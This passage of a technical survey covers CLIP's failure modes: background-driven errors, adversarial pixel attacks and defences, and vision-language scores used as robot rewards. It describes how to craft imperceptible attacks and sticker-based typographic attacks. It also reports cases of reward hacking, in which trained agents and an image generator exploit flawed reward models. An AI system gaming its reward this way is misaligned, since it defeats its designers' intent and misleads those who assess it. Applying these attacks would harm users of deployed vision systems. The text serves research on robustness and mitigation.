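| Model | New background: accuracy | New background: share of errors | Also resized: accuracy | Also resized: share of errors |
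|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Object size has the largest effect of any factor in the benchmark. CLIP's ViT-B/16 makes background-driven errors on about 7% of pictures with new backgrounds, and on about 25% when the object's size also changes. Changing the viewpoint also lowers accuracy a lot, but without a similar rise in background-driven errors. A small object covers few patches, so it contributes little to the embedding, and the prediction depends mostly on the background.

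Newer models make fewer errors overall, but not always fewer errors driven by backgrounds. SigLIP 2 is 11 points more accurate than CLIP's ViT-B/16 on the new backgrounds, yet backgrounds drive errors on about 9% of its pictures, compared with 7% for CLIP. Agarwal and colleagues credit carefully selected training data such as DataComp with reducing reliance on backgrounds, but their results are mixed. For resized objects, one of the DataComp models has the highest rate of background-driven errors of any model compared. They also recommend smaller patches, which helped in the DataComp models but lowered the rate in OpenAI's models only for resized objects.

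### What rewording can and can't do about backgrounds

A natural thing to try is to mention the background, so that it no longer counts as evidence for the class. Suppose the captions are "a waterbird on land" and "a landbird on land", and that each caption's vector is roughly the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the setting. The classifier depends on the difference between the two:

$$(w_{\text{waterbird}}+w_{\text{land}})-(w_{\text{landbird}}+w_{\text{land}})=w_{\text{waterbird}}-w_{\text{landbird}}$$

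The setting cancels out and the boundary does not move, for the same reason that a shared template can't separate the two meanings of "crane". Real text encoders are not exactly additive, so the extra words may have some effect, but there is no reason to expect them to remove the association.

Changing the class names is more likely to help. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", and a model that largely ignores how words combine will match it to pictures of water. A user could instead list species, such as "albatross" and "warbler", and sort the answers into the two groups afterwards. This would remove the word but only part of the association, because most pictures captioned "albatross" probably show the sea too.

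Narrowing the candidate list is another partial remedy. COVAR's test used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including places such as "seashore". That is a fair description of a picture of a tiny swan on a wide beach, but a user who wants only animals can leave places off the list. This wouldn't help with the stranger cases that Agarwal and colleagues found, in which a grassy field led CLIP to label a picture of something else "croquet ball".

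More detailed descriptions, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest, are likely to help only modestly with confusions between similar species, the largest group of errors in most of these tests. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, random words did about as well as real descriptions. Prompts are also likely to help only modestly with styles missing from the training data. Naming the style in the prompt gained only about four points on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas leaving renditions out of the training data lowered scores by almost 19 points across the rendition tests. Those figures come from different models, but the gap is wide enough to suggest working on the training data rather than the prompts.

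### Changes too small to see

The tiny pixel changes that defeat CLIP, fine-tuned or not, come from a simple search. An attacker who has the model looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels of picture $x$ that makes the loss $L$ for the correct caption $y$ as large as possible, within a limit $\epsilon$ on how much any colour value may change:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{where every entry of }\delta\text{ is between }-\epsilon\text{ and }\epsilon$$

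Attackers usually find a small image change that causes misclassification by calculating which direction of change raises the loss fastest, taking a small step that way, and repeating. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the attack to ten steps and a change of one level out of 255 in each colour channel, too little for anyone to notice. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 fell from 76.7% to 4.0% on six general datasets, including ImageNet, and from 71.8% to 0.3% on four datasets of pets, flowers, food and cars.

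The table compares several defences on the same model.

| Method | General, unaltered | General, attacked | Fine-grained, unaltered | Fine-grained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 76.7% | 4.0% | 71.8% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA | 60.3% | 58.9% | 35.1% | 32.4% |
| FARE | 59.6% | 58.4% | 52.6% | 48.3% |
| R-TPT | 72.9% | 41.9% | 71.4% | 45.4% |
| CSR | 76.1% | 50.9% | 71.4% | 41.1% |

TeCoA and FARE fine-tune CLIP on adversarially altered ImageNet images. They recover the most accuracy under attack on the general datasets, but they lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered images, and TeCoA loses half of its accuracy on those from the fine-grained datasets. These losses defeat much of the purpose of a classifier that accepts any category name.

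R-TPT and CSR leave the model's parameters unchanged and do extra computation on each image. R-TPT makes altered copies of the image and adjusts learned prompt vectors to suit them. On a larger CLIP model, R-TPT took 176 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.4 for CLIP alone. Nie and colleagues' method, CSR, took 4.2 milliseconds for an unaltered image and 26 for an attacked one.

These attacks mostly alter a picture's fine detail, so CSR blurs the picture and compares its embeddings before and after. Blurring barely changes an ordinary picture's embedding but changes an attacked picture's a lot, so CSR treats a cosine similarity below 0.85 between the two embeddings as a sign of attack. It then makes a small change to the suspicious picture to move its embedding toward the blurred version's and away from the attacked one.

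Some of the results are implausibly good. On a dataset of aircraft types, for example, the larger model with CSR classified 31.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 22.7% of the unaltered ones. An attack can't add information about the aircraft, but it can reveal the correct label, because the attacker has to know that label to push the picture away from it. CSR probably recovers some of that information when it pushes the picture back.

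Nie and colleagues also ran attacks that use no label and move the picture's embedding as far as possible from its original position. On ImageNet, with changes limited to four colour levels, CSR scored 60% against attacks based on the correct caption, but only 48% to 50% against the label-free ones. FARE scored about 46% in both cases. CSR's remaining advantage is mostly on unaltered pictures, where its accuracy was 62.5% and FARE's was 48.0%. An attack designed to counter CSR might lower its accuracy further.

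Choosing better captions would not protect a user from the label-free attacks either. These attacks cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 0.1% without using any caption, so changing the prompt leaves the image's embedding just as displaced. R-TPT comes closest to a defence through wording, but it uses learned prompts that no user could type.

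## Using a text prompt as the goal of a robot or a learning agent

A robot that learns by raising a CLIP score carries out a search similar to that of an attacker who alters pixels to fool CLIP, though nobody intends the robot to find mistakes. When CLIP sorts a photo collection, a rare mistake affects only a few pictures because the scores don't change the photos. A learning robot, however, tries many positions and repeats the ones that score well. If only one wrong position in 100,000 outscored the right one, the robot would come across about 100 such positions over 10 million steps of random movement, and training would then lead it back to them.

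### The similarity score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Writing a formula for the reward can be as hard as writing one for "dog". With CLIP, the user can type a sentence instead. Let $u(x_t)$ be the embedding of the camera image at step $t$, and $w$ the embedding of a sentence that describes the goal. The reward $r_t$ and the total $G$ that the agent tries to maximise are

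$$r_t=u(x_t)\cdot w,\qquad G=\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent doesn't need to know which cosine counts as a match. If all attempts last equally long, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But if some wrong position scores higher than the goal, the best behaviour is to seek out that position. Collecting a high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

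In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) preferred sentences to pictures of the goal because a picture includes details that may not matter. Given a photo of a red chair beside a yellow flower, a robot might avoid a blue chair beside a red flower, even if the user only wanted a chair next to a flowering plant.

An agent trained with the plain CLIP score as its reward learned to balance a double pendulum upside down, slightly better than with the simulator's own reward. The score did not work for pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one, stacking a yellow block on a red one, or placing a yellow block to the right of a red one. In one series of pictures, the score rose as the two objects got closer, then dipped when they were closest. CLIP's poor results on captions with swapped words suggest the same weakness with relations between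 objects.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues then used CLIP only to find the objects. They located the part of the image that contributed most to the match with a phrase such as "red block", used hand-written rules to turn the coordinates into captions, and trained a new CLIP-style model on those captions. The new model's rewards worked about as well as rewards based on the objects' true positions. The user still typed a sentence, but the researchers had already defined "on top of" and "close to" in their rules.

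### A humanoid trained from single sentences

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) got much better results from the plain score by using a larger CLIP model and goals that involve only one body. They trained a simulated humanoid robot for 10 million steps per task, using the first prompts they tried, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

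The robot learned five of the eight poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the robot's feet are round. They think CLIP can't tell hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, in which case the robot would get almost the full reward for just standing.

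Most of these poses have no ready-made formula, so one of the researchers watched 100 attempts per task and judged how long the robot held the pose. An attempt was a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps. The results come from the version of the robot with the highest CLIP reward over four training runs, so they don't show how reliably training works. But choosing that version makes this a harder test of the reward, because it favours any version that scores highly without doing the task.

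The simulator's appearance mattered a lot. With the original graphics, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. This fits the evidence that CLIP works best on the kinds of picture in its training data, but it also means that the sentence alone was not enough to specify the task, since the researchers also had to adapt the scene to the model.

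Rocamonde and colleagues also tried adding a baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot", to remove parts of the image embedding that have nothing to do with the goal. Let $b$ be the embedding of the baseline prompt, and $\bar u$ the point closest to the image embedding $u$ on the straight line through $b$ and $w$. The reward becomes

$$r=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\lambda\bar u+(1-\lambda)u-w\rVert^2$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is the ordinary cosine. With $\lambda=1$, only the image's position along the line counts. That position depends on $u\cdot(w-b)$, the same quantity that a two-caption classifier would use to choose between "kneeling" and the baseline.

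The projection made the reward smoother in a simple game where a car must climb a hill. For kneeling, it brought CLIP's scores closer to a person's labels, especially with small models. It didn't help with the three poses that the robot failed to learn, and the robot achieved the success rates above without it.

### Model size and reward hacking

The robot knelt successfully in every attempt when trained with the largest of four CLIP models, and in none when trained with the three smaller ones. Rocamonde and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for the other poses.

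They also measured how well each model's scores matched a person's labels on stored images. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, the distance they used is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. The distance shrank steadily as the models grew, with nothing to indicate where success would jump from 0% to 100%. One possible reason is that the stored images came from a robot trained with the largest model. They would not include strange positions that only a robot trained with a smaller model would have sought out.

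In *VLM-RM*, a blog post about the same project, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) report that smaller CLIP models led to some behaviour that looked like reward hacking in preliminary experiments, but that it "entirely went away" with bigger models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they don't describe the behaviour or say how often it occurred. The simulated robot also had few ways to exploit the reward, because it could move its own body but not the camera or other objects. A larger model may remove the mistakes that are easiest to find, but a longer search might still find others. Lindner and colleagues call robustness to optimisation the first major open question.

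*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later study of generative models trained by reinforcement learning, found that larger scale and better rewards reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The study did not test CLIP as a reward for robots, so it is only indirect evidence about the humanoid result.

### Images that match many captions at once

A search that can change every pixel shows how much room for error CLIP's scores leave. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image $x$ that matches many captions $w_k$, by raising its worst score:

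$$\max_x\;\min_k\;u(x)\cdot w_k$$

Ten famous paintings had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. One optimised image, unrecognisable to people, scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. Another image, optimised for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.9% of the real photographs of those classes on their own labels, and 87% of the photographs in the other 975 classes. The method also worked on SigLIP.

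Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap. Real photographs reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 even with a fitting caption, so images unlike any photograph can score much higher. Moving the image and text embeddings closer together cut the success of the 25-class image from 99.9% to 3.2%. But a new search on the repaired model found an image that still outscored 63% of the photographs. Testing a repair only on old failures can therefore make it look much more effective than it is.

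These images don't refute the humanoid result. They show that the wrong images can get very high scores, but a robot can't set pixels freely, and they don't show that its movements could produce such images. An image generator has more control over pixels. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one trained to draw a given number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge. Training led to a typographic attack that nobody had designed, in which the generator wrote the number instead of drawing that many animals. In one case, it put "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles.

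### A household robot misled by labels

CLIP's mistakes can affect a robot's actions even when the robot doesn't learn from CLIP's score. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) studies a simulated household robot that finds a named object, picks it up and carries it to another place. A detector outlines the objects in view, and CLIP compares each outlined part of the image with the name of the goal. If the highest cosine similarity exceeds 0.28, the robot marks the matching object as its goal on a map of the home.

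The researchers put a sticker with the goal object's name on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. In 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker itself but in three trials a knife in front of it. It delivered the wrong object in seven of those 40 trials. In the other 33, it carried the object to the destination but failed to put it down, which had also happened without the sticker.

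Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because real goal objects scored only 0.28 to 0.30 and the robot would start to miss them. One mistake was enough to mislead the robot for the rest of the trial, because it relied on the label stored in its map. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest running CLIP again just before the robot picks something up, but they did not test this. The sticker was still in view at that point, so CLIP might well have made the same mistake.

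The failure rate is weak evidence about existing household robots. The original robot used only the detector, which written words don't affect, and the researchers added CLIP to imitate other systems. The robot also performed poorly without stickers, completing only ten of 1,199 trials and failing only at the last step in another 49. The researchers used those 59 trials as the test set and placed the stickers where the robot would see them early.

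### Rewards from newer models

False rewards can make an agent perform worse than it would with no extra rewards. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP-style models on expert play in three difficult games and used their cosine similarities as extra rewards. On average, the agents scored 41% to 49% below agents rewarded for exploring new situations, while agents with neither kind of extra reward scored 28% below. In one game, the agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. Missing rewards did less harm than false ones, which lead the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that such hard games may exaggerate the effect.

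Generative vision-language models now often replace CLIP in this role. They can classify a video of an attempt as a success or failure, but they also produce false positives. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used rewards from Qwen3-VL to train a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

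One remedy was to have a second model rewrite the instruction, using a few demonstrations with correct labels. On a can-moving task, three demonstrations were enough to find a wording that cut false positives on those demonstrations from 26.1% to zero, though the model judging success then missed 31.2% of the real successes. Robots trained with the new instructions did better, including a real one that had to put a lid on a pot. Some of the wordings that best conveyed the goal to the model described it incorrectly, such as one that called a blue stick red.

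A simpler precaution is to require more certainty from the judge. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in a check of 40 attempts. Better judges also help. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots and found that more accurate rewards led to better-trained robots. However, a judge with high overall accuracy can still make errors that a robot will learn to exploit during training.

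### Whether errors grow with optimisation

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle of several drawers. They trained it with two models made to judge robots, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, and separately with the simulator's check of whether the correct drawer was open. A failure counts as "wrong drawer" if the robot opened the upper drawer instead. The table gives changes in percentage points.

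| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own check | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three rewards would seem to have worked if judged only by success rate. Robometer also seemed accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, and it scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

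The explanation is that training favours whatever scores above average. If $\bar r_c$ is the average reward for outcome $c$, $\bar r$ the average over all attempts and $\eta$ the strength of optimisation, the share $p_c$ of that outcome at first changes according to

$$\frac{d\log p_c}{d\eta}=\bar r_c-\bar r$$

Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64, attempts on the wrong drawer 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Training made both successes and wrong-drawer attempts more common because both scored above the overall average, even though the wrong drawer scored slightly lower than success.

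Luo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with another cube nearby. They predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training with Robometer. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two they fell from 18% to zero. The problem also appeared on a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training in simulation with Robometer, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training with the simulator's check.

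On the drawer task, wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint as the robot's behaviour moved further from where it had started, so gentler training only slowed this growth. In a more restricted set-up, one optimisation method pushed so hard towards Robometer's highest scores that the robot succeeded less often. Some runs in that set-up used LIV, which scores the similarity between an image and a sentence much as CLIP does, and LIV also increased wrong-object failures in some cases. These failures can grow while the robot gets better at its task, although they did not grow in the two harmless cube arrangements.

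The most effective fix was to change the images that Robometer judged. After each attempt, the researchers moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original place in the simulator, then rendered new images for Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points and success rose by 14.1, about the same as with the simulator's own check. On the cube task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The method requires a simulator that can move the other objects back, but no labelled attempts.
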